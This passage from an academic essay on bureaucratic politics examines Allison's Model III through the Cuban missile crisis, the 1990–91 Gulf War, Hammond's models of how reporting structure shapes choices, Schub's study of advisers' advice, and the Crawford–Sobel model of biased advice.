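*Bureaucratic Politics and the Foreign Policy Process* (Hoyt 2000) seeks a middle position between Allison and his critics, proposing that Model III applies only when a group makes the decision, no single member can settle it alone, and the members disagree. These conditions fit the override game and the voting example fairly well, since a president who can overrule people without penalty, or who holds more than half the influence, does not need to bargain. Hoyt argues that the missile crisis fully met only the third condition and was therefore a poor case for Allison to choose. On 20 October, for instance, the advisers presented four plans. Kennedy ruled out combining the blockade with an offer to negotiate over American bases, and chose to combine it with an ultimatum.

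Part of Hoyt's argument is that Kennedy was hardly present, but the secret recordings contradict this. Following Allison's 1971 account, Hoyt says that Kennedy missed every ExCom meeting on 18 October until the evening. The recordings include a long meeting that Kennedy chaired that morning. Late that night he dictated a note for himself describing how opinion had shifted during the day from an air strike towards a blockade. This makes ExCom look more like a real group than Hoyt allows, but the group was changing its mind through argument, and its role was to advise Kennedy.

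Krasner objects most strongly to Allison's treatment of the options that Kennedy rejected first. Allison gives many reasons why Kennedy could not do nothing or rely on diplomacy, such as that he would have lost the confidence of his administration, hurt his party in November, alarmed allies and perhaps faced impeachment. Krasner replies that these reasons imply any president would have done the same. He thinks a different man could have chosen differently, and points out that Kennedy's own book, *Profiles in Courage*, was about politicians who risked their careers for their values. He also thinks the idea that officials are trapped by the bureaucracy around them is dangerous for democracy, because voters cannot sensibly punish leaders for what they could not control, but this is a reason to dislike Model III rather than evidence that it is false.

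A defender of Model III can point out that almost every item on Allison's list is a cost that other people could impose on Kennedy, which is what *c* stands for in the override game. The defender can add that bargaining power may not show up in a transcript. In the game, the adviser proposes 0.4 and the president accepts at once. So the absence of open haggling in ExCom is weaker evidence against bargaining than Bendor and Hammond suggest. But the people on the list who could have hurt Kennedy most were in Congress, the electorate and allied capitals, and Model III describes bargaining among officials.

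The best evidence comes from 27 October. That morning Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. In the recordings Kennedy says repeatedly that most people would regard this as a fair trade, while most of his advisers object that it would damage the NATO alliance. Krasner, writing before the recordings were public, noted that Kennedy refused to bomb an anti-aircraft site that day, although ExCom had decided on it after the U-2 was shot down. That evening Kennedy met a smaller group and, without the rest of ExCom knowing, sent his brother to give the Soviet ambassador the private assurance about Turkey. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, recalled that Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, suggested the form of the assurance and that those present quickly agreed. Rusk said in 1987 that Kennedy had also prepared a way to have the United Nations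 propose the trade publicly if the private message failed.

This fits Krasner's view that the president picks the players, since Kennedy settled the matter by changing who was in the room. It also shows that overruling people could hurt him politically. He insisted on secrecy, which keeps *c* low because an adviser's friends in Congress cannot punish a concession they have not heard about. Allison did not have all of this evidence when he wrote. Sorensen, who edited Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis, admitted in 1989 that he had removed the explicit deal from it.

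The later recordings therefore strengthen the case that Kennedy decided. They do not restore Allison's claim that the decision was a resultant of bargaining, because the outcome was close to what Kennedy had been arguing for all day. Krasner accepts that Allison's argument is stronger about what happened after the president decided, since Kennedy spent nearly all his time on the crisis and still could not control how his government carried out the blockade. Krasner also allows that a president short of time may have to accept the options that agencies give him.

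### The Gulf crisis of 1990–91

Allison and Halperin argued in 1972 that agencies keep competing for roles and missions in a crisis, perhaps even more than usual. Their critics expected less competition, because a crisis concentrates the president's attention and rallies the public behind him. In *Models of Crisis Decision Making and the 1990–91 Gulf War*, Monten and Bennett (2010) compared these views using the American response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The case should have favoured Allison and Halperin's view, since the Cold War was ending, the defence budget was shrinking and the armed services were competing for what was left.

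The president dominated the main choices. In the first days, Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to defend Saudi Arabia and rely on sanctions, while the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, wanted stronger action. President George H. W. Bush let them argue, then told reporters that the aggression against Kuwait would not stand. He had consulted his team very little beforehand, and the statement surprised Powell in particular. In October the generals presented a plan to attack straight into the Iraqi lines. Bush and his aides disliked it and demanded a better one. On 30 October he agreed to raise the force in the region from 230,000 troops to 500,000.

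In this last decision, Bush got his offensive and the generals got the enormous force they had asked for. This could be read as a bargain, but Cheney also argued strongly for the larger force, and nobody seems to have given up a preferred policy to get it. The generals had more influence over which plans existed. In August, Cheney thought his options were too narrow and sent his own military aides to ask the services for more, and Powell told one of the aides to stop "freelancing". In terms of the override game, the adviser's strength came from making the proposals, and Cheney tried to weaken it by finding other people to make them.

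Competition between the services was much more visible in how the war was fought. Air Force planners wanted to win it with air power alone and concentrated on targets in Baghdad, while Army commanders complained that air strikes were not hitting the Iraqi units in front of them often enough. The Marines wanted an amphibious landing, but General Norman Schwarzkopf, the commander in the region, rejected it, partly because of sea mines.

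Monten and Bennett think that much of this had less to do with budgets than with organizational culture, each service's shared beliefs about its purpose. Their best example is the A-10, a slow, ungainly plane built to support ground troops. The Air Force had long disliked it, and Powell and Schwarzkopf had to insist on sending more. About 150 A-10s destroyed roughly a quarter of Iraq's tanks and artillery pieces. Afterwards the Air Force returned to its plan to cut the A-10 fleet by 75 percent, although a service that only wanted money could have used this record to ask for more planes.

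Monten and Bennett therefore conclude that presidents are strongest in setting the agenda and choosing among options, while agencies are strongest in drafting the options, carrying them out and settling budgets. This agrees with Krasner's concession about implementation and, if a crisis makes it easier to overrule people, with the first version of the override game. However, the evidence comes from one war under one president, and some of it fits several models. Monten and Bennett admit, for instance, that Powell's insistence on heavy ground forces may simply have been good military judgement. Perlmutter also supports the presidential view in *The Presidential Political Center and Foreign Policy*. He argues that leaders at the political centre have always conducted security policy mainly by themselves and that this centre has grown stronger in the United States since 1945.

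The bargaining that Allison described was easiest to see after the war. When the Pentagon wrote its report on the war's lessons, the services argued over whether to call the bombing "air operations" or an "air campaign", because "campaign" suggested that the bombing was the main effort, while "operations" suggested that it supported another service's.

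## How reporting structure changes which option a leader chooses

The services quarreled over the Pentagon's Gulf War report partly because the Pentagon is divided into services. If it were divided differently, officers would still disagree about air power, but different people in different offices would have the argument. Bendor and Hammond complain that Model III leaves out this effect of structure. Allison describes politics in a hierarchy but says almost nothing about how the hierarchy affects the politics. He mentions "action-channels" and "the rules of the game" but never explains what would happen if they were different.

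They find the gap odd, because Allison discussed at length a scholar who had started to fill it. In a 1962 study of the 1950 defence budget, the political scientist Warner Schilling considered plans to replace the land, sea and air forces with commands for limited war, all-out war and continental defence. He expected the conflicts to continue in different parts of the organization, though some people claimed that such plans would reduce the rivalry between the services. The Air Force and the Navy's existing dispute over whether to launch a nuclear strike from land or from sea would take place inside the all-out war command, and the Air Force's internal argument over money for tactical and strategic aircraft would become a dispute between two commands.

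Schilling thought this would change "the political conditions under which these issues would be argued and resolved". A commander can settle a dispute inside his command, whereas a dispute between commands is more likely to reach the defence secretary or the president, who may care about different things. But Schilling claimed only that the outcome might change, and one needs a model to say when it would and in which direction.

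### Structure as an agenda

Thomas Hammond had been working on such a model before he and Bendor wrote their critique, so the line of research they recommend is partly his own. He set out the approach in a 1986 article, *Agenda Control, Organizational Structure, and Bureaucratic Politics*. Policymakers compare pieces of information, options, and proposals for carrying out a decision. An organization's structure affects who compares what with what, so the same people may choose different policies under different structures.

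The order of votes in a legislature can have a similar effect. Suppose three legislators rank three bills as *x*, *y*, *z*; *y*, *z*, *x*; and *z*, *x*, *y*. Then *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z*, and *z* beats *x*, each by two votes to one. If the legislature votes on two of the bills and then puts the winner against the third, the third bill always wins, so whoever sets the order decides which bill passes.

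Reporting structure also affects what an organization detects, even when everyone in it wants the same thing. Suppose an intelligence desk raises an alarm when at least two of its reports look suspicious, and one agent, one refugee and one photograph all point to the same district of Cuba. If each desk handles one type of source, each sees a single suspicious report and nobody raises an alarm. Organizing the desks by district would put all three reports on one desk, which would raise the alarm. But that arrangement could miss a pattern that a refugee desk would catch, such as three refugees describing the same strange truck in three different districts. Allison treated the CIA's handling of reports as routine, not politics, and did not ask whether a different arrangement of desks would have found the missiles sooner.

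### Four options and two departments

An invented example shows how reporting structure can change a leader's choice. The leader has two department heads, a diplomat and a general, and must choose among four options. Each person ranks the options as follows.

| | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Blockade | Strike | Diplomacy | Invasion |
| Diplomat | Diplomacy | Blockade | Strike | Invasion |
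| General | Strike | Invasion | Blockade | Diplomacy |

Each head examines two of the options and sends one to the leader, who picks between the two he receives and cannot ask for the others. The heads report sincerely, meaning that each sends the option he prefers. Nobody bargains or misdescribes an option. Officials can also bias the report itself, but that is a separate problem.

Suppose the leader divides the options by severity. The diplomat compares diplomacy with the blockade and sends up diplomacy. The general compares the strike with the invasion and sends up the strike. The leader prefers the strike to diplomacy, so he orders the strike.

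Now suppose the leader divides the options by whether they need ships. The diplomat takes the two that don't, diplomacy and the strike, and sends up diplomacy. The general takes the two that do, the blockade and the invasion, and sends up the invasion. The leader prefers diplomacy to an invasion, so he chooses diplomacy.

The same three people with the same preferences ordered an air strike under one reporting structure and opened talks under the other. The leader did not see the blockade, his first choice, under either. Running both structures at once would not have helped, because both drop the blockade and he would have received only diplomacy, the strike and the invasion.

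The blockade loses in the hierarchy even though it would beat each of the other options by two to one if the three voted, whatever the order of the votes. It loses because a single person makes each of the early comparisons, and in both structures that person prefers the alternative.

The example also complicates Model III's idea of influence. An observer who saw only the division by severity would conclude that the general was powerful, because the leader did what the general wanted, and one who saw only the division by ships would conclude the same about the diplomat. But neither man's support or skill differs between the two cases. An analyst who infers officials' influence from whose policy won may therefore be measuring the effect of the reporting structure.

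### When officials look ahead

The heads in this example are rather naive. The diplomat sends up diplomacy without asking whether the leader would choose it over the general's option. Suppose instead that both heads report strategically. Each knows everyone's rankings and sends up the option that will lead to the result he likes best.

Under the division by severity, the general's best move is to send up the strike. If the diplomat sends up diplomacy, the leader will choose the strike over it, but would not choose an invasion over it. If the diplomat sends up the blockade, the leader will choose it whatever the general does. The diplomat can predict that the general will send up the strike, so he knows that sending up diplomacy would lead to the strike, his third choice, and that sending up the blockade would lead to the blockade, his second. He sends up the blockade, and the leader chooses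 it.

Under the division by ships, the diplomat still does best to send up diplomacy. If the general sent up an invasion, the leader would choose diplomacy, which is the general's last choice. The general therefore sends up the blockade, his third choice, and the leader chooses it.

When both heads look ahead, only one recommendation changes in each structure, the one from the head who handles the blockade, and the difference between the two structures disappears. The same happens if only that head looks ahead. If only the other does, the results are the same as when both are sincere.

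There are six ways to give each head two of the options, and looking ahead does not make all six equivalent.

| Diplomat compares | General compares | Choice with sincere heads | Choice with strategic heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy, blockade | Strike, invasion | Strike | Blockade |
| Strike, invasion | Diplomacy, blockade | Blockade | Blockade |
| Diplomacy, strike | Blockade, invasion | Diplomacy | Blockade |
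| Blockade, invasion | Diplomacy, strike | Blockade | Blockade |
| Diplomacy, invasion | Blockade, strike | Strike | Strike |
| Blockade, strike | Diplomacy, invasion | Blockade | Blockade |

The exception is in the fifth row, where the general holds both of the leader's favourite options. The leader will prefer either one to anything the diplomat can offer, so the general in effect makes the decision. His power comes from making the proposal, as the adviser's did in the override game.

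Theorists of legislatures have found something similar. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, a large literature held that whoever sets the agenda is close to a dictator when members vote sincerely, but much weaker when they vote strategically. That literature assumed one special kind of agenda, which Congress and its committees often do not use. The article finds that the agenda has more influence on the outcome, even with strategic voters, when it can take any form that common parliamentary practice permits.

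So how much structure matters in the example depends on how far ahead the officials look and whether one of them controls all the options the leader would seriously consider. Looking ahead requires knowledge that officials may lack in a crisis. If the diplomat wrongly believes that the leader prefers diplomacy to a strike, he sends up diplomacy and the leader chooses the strike. In October 1962 Kennedy's view moved from the air strike to the blockade within a few days, so even his closest advisers could not have been sure which option he would choose.

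### Why no hierarchy is neutral

*The Impossibility of a Neutral Hierarchy*, published by Hammond and Paul Thomas in 1989, argues that no reporting structure can pass options along without affecting the choice.

A structure is neutral if the same people would make the same choice under every other structure, whatever their preferences. In the small hierarchy above, no structure that gives two options to each head is neutral. The options in any such structure can be renamed so that the diplomat's pair is diplomacy and the blockade, and the general's pair is the strike and the invasion. If everyone has the rankings in the first table, sincere heads then produce the strike, but they would produce diplomacy under the division by ships. The same argument works for strategic heads if the options are renamed to match the fifth row of the second table, where the strike wins although the other five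 structures lead to the blockade.

This result shows that for every structure there are some preferences for which another structure would lead to a different choice, but not that those preferences are common. If both heads shared the leader's ranking, the blockade would win every comparison and all six structures would lead to it. Krasner argues that presidents choose people who share their values, which would reduce the effect of structure as well as the need to bargain.

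But one loyal appointee may not be enough. Suppose the leader replaces the diplomat with someone who shares his ranking, and both heads report sincerely. If the options are divided by severity, the new diplomat sends up the blockade and the leader gets his first choice. If they are divided by ships, the general still handles the blockade and drops it, so the leader ends up with the strike. The ally has to head the department that makes the important comparison, and the leader may not know in advance which one that is.

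The number of levels in a hierarchy also affects which proposals reach the leader. Suppose 27 analysts work in sections of three, and three sections make up each of three divisions. At every level, a superior adopts any proposal that at least two of three subordinates support. A proposal can then reach the top with the support of only eight analysts, or about 30 percent, if there are two of them in each of two sections in each of two divisions. If the same eight analysts sit in eight different sections, no section will recommend the proposal. Gerrymandering uses the same arithmetic. With six levels of superiors and 729 analysts, 64 well-placed analysts are enough, or about 9 percent.

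Extra levels can also cause good proposals to be rejected by mistake. If each superior approves 80 percent of good proposals, 80 percent get through one level but only 51 percent get through three. Managers who understood this would reject fewer proposals. If each approved 93 percent of the good ones, about 80 percent would again get through all three levels.

Researchers disagree about whether managers behave this way. Reitzig and Maciejovsky, who study companies, describe two bodies of research with opposite, previously untested predictions. Information economists expect middle managers to pass more suggestions upward as the hierarchy grows, so that the company does not miss good ones. Organizational psychologists expect them to pass fewer, because managers in such hierarchies worry about how their superiors will judge them and feel they have little control. If the psychologists are right,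 adding levels to a government would filter out more options, because more people could drop an option and each would be more likely to do so.

### Looking for the filter in October 1962

Allison seems to have thought that hierarchy mattered little in the missile crisis. He wrote that ExCom worked "with minimal reliance on the standard channels" down to the lower levels of government. Bendor and Hammond reply that hierarchy may still have mattered, because the heads of the agencies sat on ExCom and their hierarchies may already have shaped what they knew and proposed. They also suspect that informal arrangements usually develop to get around the formal structure and are therefore influenced by it. ExCom could be an example.

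The top level of government in the Cuban missile crisis shows little sign of the filter in the four-option example. All six options that Allison lists came before ExCom, and the blockade reached Kennedy. The two groups that wrote up the blockade and the air strike on 19 October also had no power to drop each other's option.

The departments are a better place to look for filtering, because officials there chose between versions of an option. The best candidate from the Cuban missile crisis is the "surgical" air strike, which Air Force planners passed over in favor of their larger plan. ExCom had thought of the small strike itself, so the planners could not hide it, but ExCom relied on them to judge whether it would work. This looks like filtering, although a planning routine could explain it equally well.

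To tell these explanations apart, a historian would need the planning papers that the departments wrote before their chiefs went to the meetings, showing which versions the staff compared, who compared them, and what they dropped. The historian would also need some evidence that Kennedy would have preferred a dropped version to the ones he received, and that an office comparing a different set of options would have sent it to him. The secret recordings are of limited use here because they begin after the staff had done this work.

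Strategic reporting would produce different evidence. An official who looks ahead recommends something other than his favourite because he expects his favourite to lose. McNamara's choice of the blockade as a fallback resembles the diplomat's choice in the example. But McNamara may have come to think the blockade was the best policy, and what he said in front of Kennedy would sound the same either way. A private note from those days in which he ranked the options and wrote which ones he thought the president would accept would be much better evidence.

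## The claim that officials argue for the agencies they lead

In the four-option example, the diplomat likes diplomacy best and the general likes the strike best. Allison thought that officials in real governments often favor their own agencies' options in this way. He summarized the idea as "Where you stand depends on where you sit", which political scientists also call Miles' Law. If he was right, someone who knew only a government's organization chart could predict who would argue for what in the next crisis. In 1999 Allison and Zelikow made a somewhat weaker claim, that an official's seat "yields significant clues about a likely stand".

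Even the weaker claim can be tested. If it is true, diplomats should recommend force less often than defence officials do in a crisis, and an official who moves from one department to the other should change his advice.

### Seats without bargains

The proposition is part of Model III, but it does not follow from the idea that policy comes from bargaining. Bargaining requires that officials want different things, for whatever reason. Two officials might bargain because one fought in a war and the other did not, and they would strike much the same deal if they swapped offices. Conversely, every official might argue only for his own agency before a president who then decides alone, without bargaining. Bendor and Hammond therefore find it unclear what we could conclude about Model III if the proposition proved false.

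Along with several earlier critics, they also point out that the proposition conflicts with other parts of the model. Allison called personality the "hard core" of bureaucratic politics. He wrote that each official arrives with "baggage", such as a commitment to certain projects or debts to groups in society. The two ideas fit together only if the model includes a weight for each:

stand = *w* × (what the agency wants) + (1 − *w*) × (what the person would want anyway)

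The famous line suggests that *w* is close to 1, but the passage on personality suggests a much lower value. Since Allison gave no value for *w*, almost any stand is compatible with Model III.

The ExCom debates show the difficulty with this claim. McNamara ran the Pentagon but was among the more cautious members from early on, while many of his uniformed subordinates wanted to attack. Acheson, a former secretary of state, argued for the air strike. Sorensen had no agency behind him, and Bundy had at most a small White House staff. Robert Kennedy headed the Justice Department, which had no obvious stake in how the missiles were removed from Cuba. The proposition yields no prediction for Sorensen, Bundy or Robert Kennedy, two of whom were the advisers the president trusted most.

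A defender can reply that a defence secretary spends much of his time restraining the armed services, so McNamara's position predicts caution. That may be true, but if McNamara had wanted to bomb the missile sites, the same defender could have cited the Pentagon's interest in using its forces. *Informing the Leader* (Schub 2022) makes this complaint about a 2017 article that explains Hillary Clinton's hawkish stands as secretary of state by competing interests within her department. If analysts can work out an agency's interests only after seeing what its head recommended, nothing could refute the theory.

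### What an office knows

Schub proposes that an official's office affects what he knows and reports, but not how warlike his advice is. In his theory, a leader has too little time to study an adversary and leaves this to advisers who run specialized agencies. Defence officials study the adversary's forces, weapons and doctrine. Diplomats study its politics, including how united the country is, how determined its leaders are, and whether a military victory would bring the political result their own leader wants.

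In meetings, advisers stick to what they know best, and leaders encourage this. President Obama, for example, reportedly criticized his secretary of state, John Kerry, for bringing him military plans for Syria.

Schub adds that political facts, such as an adversary's resolve, are usually harder to establish than military ones, such as the presence of missiles, which a reconnaissance plane can photograph. Schub expects diplomats to express more uncertainty than defence officials, partly because of this difference and partly because experts recognize the gaps in their own field. Schub also considers a rival explanation, that the State Department attracts or trains people who hedge.

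### Sixty-one crises

To test the theory, Schub collected 61 occasions between the Eisenhower and Carter administrations when a president and his advisers discussed using force abroad. His main evidence is what advisers told the president in memos and meetings, taken mostly from the State Department's published series of historical documents. For the missile crisis, he added the ExCom transcripts. The collection contains about 5,400 remarks or memos by 176 people.

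To measure the subject of the advice, Schub labelled 475 short passages as political or military by hand. A research assistant gave the same label to 82 percent of them. A program then learned which words go with each label, and it was right about 88 percent of the time on passages held back from its training. It gave each agency in each crisis a score from 0 (all military) to 1 (all political). To measure uncertainty, Schub calculated the share of words that expressed it, such as "possibility" and "unpredictable". To measure policy, he read the documents, with some help from memoirs and histories, and judged whether the civilians at State or at Defense wanted the more aggressive course.

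| Measure | Whom Schub compared with State | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Political content (0 to 1) | All other agencies | State higher by 0.09 (standard error 0.03) |
| Political content (0 to 1) | Defense and the Joint Chiefs | State higher by 0.16 (0.04) |
| Uncertain words (percent of all words) | All other agencies | State higher by 0.61 (0.29) |
| Uncertain words (percent of all words) | Defense and the Joint Chiefs | State higher by 0.91 (0.36) |
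| More aggressive advice | Defense civilians | Defense in 18 crises, State in 15, no real difference in 28 |

The first four rows compare agencies within the same crisis, so they do not simply reflect State taking part in more political or more confusing crises.

The result on subject matter is solid. After North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, defence officials compared air strikes with mining North Korean harbours, while State officials discussed how Moscow would react and how Pyongyang would answer a diplomatic approach. The exception is the White House's National Security Council staff, whose advice was close to State's when Schub classified each agency's advice as either political or military, with no scores in between.

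The result on uncertainty is weaker. The gap of 0.61 percentage points is about six extra words in every thousand. Schub also compared how well his statistical model fits the data with and without a term for the State Department. The data support including the term by a factor of 116 for subject matter but only 2.6 for uncertainty. The pattern is easier to see in individual cases. Before the American intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1965, defence officials were sure that two divisions or fewer could stabilize the island, while a State official warned that the loyalties of troops outside the capital were "still uncertain".

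Schub's evidence on why diplomats hedge is even weaker. Advice with more political content contains more uncertain words, which supports the idea that the subject itself is uncertain. His test of whether diplomats are especially good at seeing gaps in political knowledge gave an estimate of 0.57 with a standard error of 1.77. That is too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction, though Schub reads the positive sign as some support. The evidence also doesn't rule out the rival explanation that hedging is a general habit at the State Department.

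### What the count of 18 to 15 can rule out

The last row of the table directly tests Allison's claim and contradicts its strong version. The two departments wanted much the same thing in nearly half the crises, and when they differed, Defense was the more aggressive side only slightly more often than the other department.

A weaker tendency could still exist. If each crisis is scored 1 when Defense was more aggressive, −1 when State was, and 0 otherwise, the average is 3/61, or about 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.09, which matches Schub's reported p-value of 0.61. The 95 percent interval runs from −0.14 to 0.24. At its upper end, Defense would be the more aggressive department in about 14 more of the 61 crises than State would, which most people would call a significant clue. If Defense were the hawkish side in 65 percent of disagreements, a standard test on 33 disagreements would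 detect this only about one time in three.

The president's power of appointment creates a subtler problem, because it can hide a department's influence on its head. Suppose policies lie on a scale of forcefulness from 0 to 100 and the president wants 40. The State Department pulls its head towards 20, the Pentagon pulls its head towards 80, and *w* is 0.5. A president who is wary of the Pentagon appoints a dove whose own view is 0 to run it, and the dove recommends 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 0 = 40. The president gives State to someone whose own view is 60, and she recommends 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 40. The two department heads recommend the same policy, although the Pentagon has moved the dove 40 points and State has moved her 20. If they swapped jobs, the dove would recommend 10 and she would recommend 70.

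Schub expected presidents to choose advisers who agree with them, which is one reason he thought the proposition should fail in crises. But his count cannot distinguish advisers who agree because their offices have no effect on their views from those who agree because the president offset that effect by choosing them. Following the same person from one office to another would help. George Marshall ran the State Department and later the Pentagon, and James Schlesinger ran the CIA before he became defence secretary. But there are few such people, and they faced different crises in each job.

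One of Schub's examples shows officials' advice changing while they held the same posts. In 1969 William Rogers, the secretary of state, opposed bombing Cambodia, and Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, approved it. In December 1972 Laird opposed sending B-52 bombers against industrial sites in Hanoi and Haiphong, and Rogers consented. Neither fixed departmental interests nor fixed personal views can easily explain this reversal. Schub suggests, without claiming to have shown it, that each man was responding to what he had learned.

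Hawkishness is also a crude measure of what an agency wants. The Air Force and the Army both wanted to fight Iraq in 1991 but disagreed about how, which a measure of aggressiveness would miss. Schub deliberately left uniformed officers out of his measure because they have conflicting motives, such as a concern about casualties. His evidence also comes mostly from what presidents heard, although he checked some of his judgements about policy against what officials said elsewhere. In a preliminary look, internal State and Defense messages from one crisis, the 1975 seizure of the American ship *Mayaguez*, showed the same differences in subject matter and uncertainty. Schub still thinks that officials may argue for their agencies more openly when the president is not listening, and that Allison's claim may hold better outside crises.

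The measure of subject matter shows whether an adviser talked about politics or about military forces, but not whether he slanted what he said. A defence secretary who talks only about missiles can still pick the figures that favour a strike.

### How much a biased adviser can convey

A slanted report may still be useful. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of advice from someone whose goals differ from the listener's.

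Let *z* be the amount of force a situation calls for, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The adviser knows *z* and the president does not. The president wants to use exactly *z*, and the adviser wants him to use *z* + *b*, where *b* is the adviser's bias. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the force he wants and the force the president uses. The adviser can say anything without penalty, and the president cannot check it.

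The president cannot rely on an exact report of *z*, because an adviser who expected to be believed would add *b* to the true number. The president would learn to subtract *b*, so the adviser would add more. The adviser can be credible by reporting only which of several ranges contains *z*, and the president then chooses the middle of that range.

The adviser reports honestly only if he is indifferent between two neighbouring ranges when *z* lies on the boundary between them. Let the lower range have length *L* and the upper one length *M*. Their middles lie *L*/2 below the boundary and *M*/2 above it, so the point halfway between the middles is (*M* − *L*)/4 above the boundary. The adviser is indifferent if that point is his ideal, which is *b* above the boundary. This gives *M* = *L* + 4*b*, so each range is 4*b* longer than the one below it.

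With *N* ranges, the lengths add up to *N* × *L* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, where *L* is now the length of the lowest range. This sum has to equal 1, and *L* has to be positive, so *N* ranges are possible only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

If *b* is 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the adviser can send at most three distinguishable messages. The three ranges have lengths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53. If *b* is 0.25, the left side is already 1 for two ranges, so nothing the adviser says can inform the president.

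| Bias *b* | Most messages | President's average loss if he listens | President's average loss if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.063 |

A president with no advice loses 0.083 on average. An adviser with a bias of 0.05 removes about four-fifths of that loss, even though the president knows about the bias and learns only which of three ranges applies. Agency heads could therefore be very useful to a president even if Allison's line is true.

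The last column shows that the president would do better still by letting the adviser decide, because the adviser uses everything he knows and misses the president's ideal by only *b*. But the president would have to commit to not interfering, since once he saw the adviser's choice he could work out *z* and would want to overrule it. Few presidents would make that commitment about the use of force.

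The ranges are also unequal. A hawkish adviser's report that little force is needed is fairly precise, but his report that a lot is needed covers more than half the scale. A president should therefore learn more from an adviser who speaks against his known bias. The head of the Tactical Air Command did something like this when he told Kennedy about the limits of an air strike.

The model leaves out some ways a real president can guard against a biased adviser, such as asking a second agency, checking some claims later, and dismissing an adviser who exaggerated. It also makes the president's problem easier than in real life by assuming that the president knows the size of the bias and that the adviser knows the truth. Even when *b* is small, there is always another equilibrium in which the president ignores the adviser and the adviser says nothing useful.

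### The person in the seat

If officials' positions explain little about who is hawkish, perhaps differences between individuals explain more. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, studied the records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Schub co-wrote the study, so it is not an independent check on his earlier article.

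They needed to know how hawkish each of 1,134 participants was without inferring it from what they said in the meetings. They found Cold War surveys in which members of the foreign policy elite had answered fifteen questions about the use of force. They used the answers to train a model to predict hawkishness from facts such as party, birth decade, education and military or diplomatic experience, then applied it to the meeting participants.

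In a random sample of 425 meetings hand-coded for calls for force or conflict, people at the 80th percentile of estimated hawkishness were 72 percent more likely to make such a call than people at the 20th. The most hawkish speaker in an administration also used fewer words about diplomacy than the least hawkish one, by about 73 percent of the average.

Presidents probably took this advice seriously. In a separate sample of 258 meetings, about a third of the presidents' remarks asked for information or opinions, and 64 percent of the meetings contained some debate. Across all the meetings, presidents made 950 decisions about adversaries, of which 702 were conflictual, such as making a threat or using force. The more hawks dominated a meeting, the more conflictual its decisions were, even after Jost and colleagues controlled for the president's own hawkishness. They compared meetings within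 the same administration, which removes differences between presidents, but a president who already expected to use force may have invited more hawks.

These findings count against the idea that an official's views depend only on the office he holds, but they do not cleanly separate the office from the person. The prediction uses both current and past service as a military officer or diplomat. Dropping current affiliation did not change the results, but past experience remained in the model, and a general's Army career is both his biography and a series of offices. The estimates show chairmen of the Joint Chiefs as generally more hawkish than secretaries of state, but this is partly because the model counts military service. The contrast among secretaries of state is more informative. Alexander Haig is estimated to be far more hawkish than Cyrus Vance, who never took the most aggressive position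 in any crisis in Schub's documents.

The effect of advice also depends on how the leader weighs it, whoever gives it. In *Bureaucrats Versus the Ballot Box in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, Christensen and Redd (2004) ran an experiment in which either advisers who represented organizations or a separate political adviser judged each option's political consequences. In both cases, political judgements were noncompensatory, meaning that good scores on other criteria could not make up for a bad score on politics. Suppose a strike scores 9 on military grounds and 2 on domestic politics, and a blockade scores 5 on each. The strike has the higher total, 11 to 10, but a leader who first drops any option below 3 on politics chooses the blockade.

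Christensen and Redd also found that having several bureaucratic advisers could change the political judgements and the final choice. An agency head who advises on what voters will tolerate may therefore be able to get an option rejected without arguing against it on its merits. The experiment shows how people respond to such advice, but not whether real agency heads give it.

More recent work treats the effect of office as variable. *Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics* (Jost 2025) reviews the field and finds that officials' influence depends on how centralized decisions are and how leaders select officials. *The Role of Advisors* (2025), by Jost and the same three coauthors as in the study of meetings, lists organizational affiliation, ideology and social environment as influences on the policies advisers promote. This is closer to Allison's view than Schub's article was.

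In *Lost in Transmission*, Casler and Jost (2025) argue that a government's institutions can also garble the messages it sends in a crisis, so that an adversary may misread a state whose leader has been clear at home. They use sources from six countries to study India's negotiations with China in 1962 and with Pakistan in 1965.

### Which seats, and which stands

The evidence supports Schub's revision of the famous line, "what you know depends on where you sit", for the civilian heads of the State and Defense departments when they advised American presidents during Cold War crises. Which department they led strongly affected the subjects they raised and probably affected how much doubt they expressed. Nobody has shown that it made them hawks or doves, though a modest effect on their hawkishness is possible.

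Allison's original proposition holds up better for the armed services, if "stand" means a position on missions, weapons and methods. Examples are the Air Force's attitude to the A-10 and the services' quarrel over the Gulf War report. The Joint Chiefs' support for an air strike in 1962 also fits, but a single crisis cannot show whether their support came from their posts or their careers. The proposition makes no prediction for officials without an agency.

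Schub expects his version of the claim to apply in most other countries, as long as several specialized agencies have access to the leader and the leader can choose and dismiss advisers without terrifying them. The prime minister of a coalition government may not be free to choose advisers. In a military junta, officers are likely to advise on political questions too. Former members of Saddam Hussein's government have said that nobody dared to challenge his view of events before the 2003 war. In a government like that, an analyst could infer little from an adviser's office about the position he would take or what he knows.

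## How poor information inside a government can lead to war

In Crawford and Sobel's model, a biased adviser leaves a president less accurately informed, but there is no foreign opponent. The games about the 1962 Cuban missile crisis include an opponent, but each government knows its own preferences. Several political scientists have combined the two approaches in models where a leader bargains with another state while relying on what his own officials tell him.

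### A demand and an answer

These models build on crisis bargaining, in which two states divide a disputed good and fight if they fail to agree. In the simplest version, which James Fearon studied in 1995, state A demands a share of a good worth 1, and state B either accepts what is left or fights. If they fight, A wins the whole good with probability *p*, and each side loses *c* from the fighting. A expects *p* − *c* from a war, and B expects 1 − *p* − *c*. B accepts any demand up to *p* + *c*, because that leaves B at least as much as it expects from fighting.

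If both sides know *p*, A demands *p* + *c*, B accepts, and there is no war. If A is stronger, it gets a larger share, but war is no more likely. An essay from IGCC (2025), a University of California institute that studies conflict, treats this as a basic point of bargaining theory.

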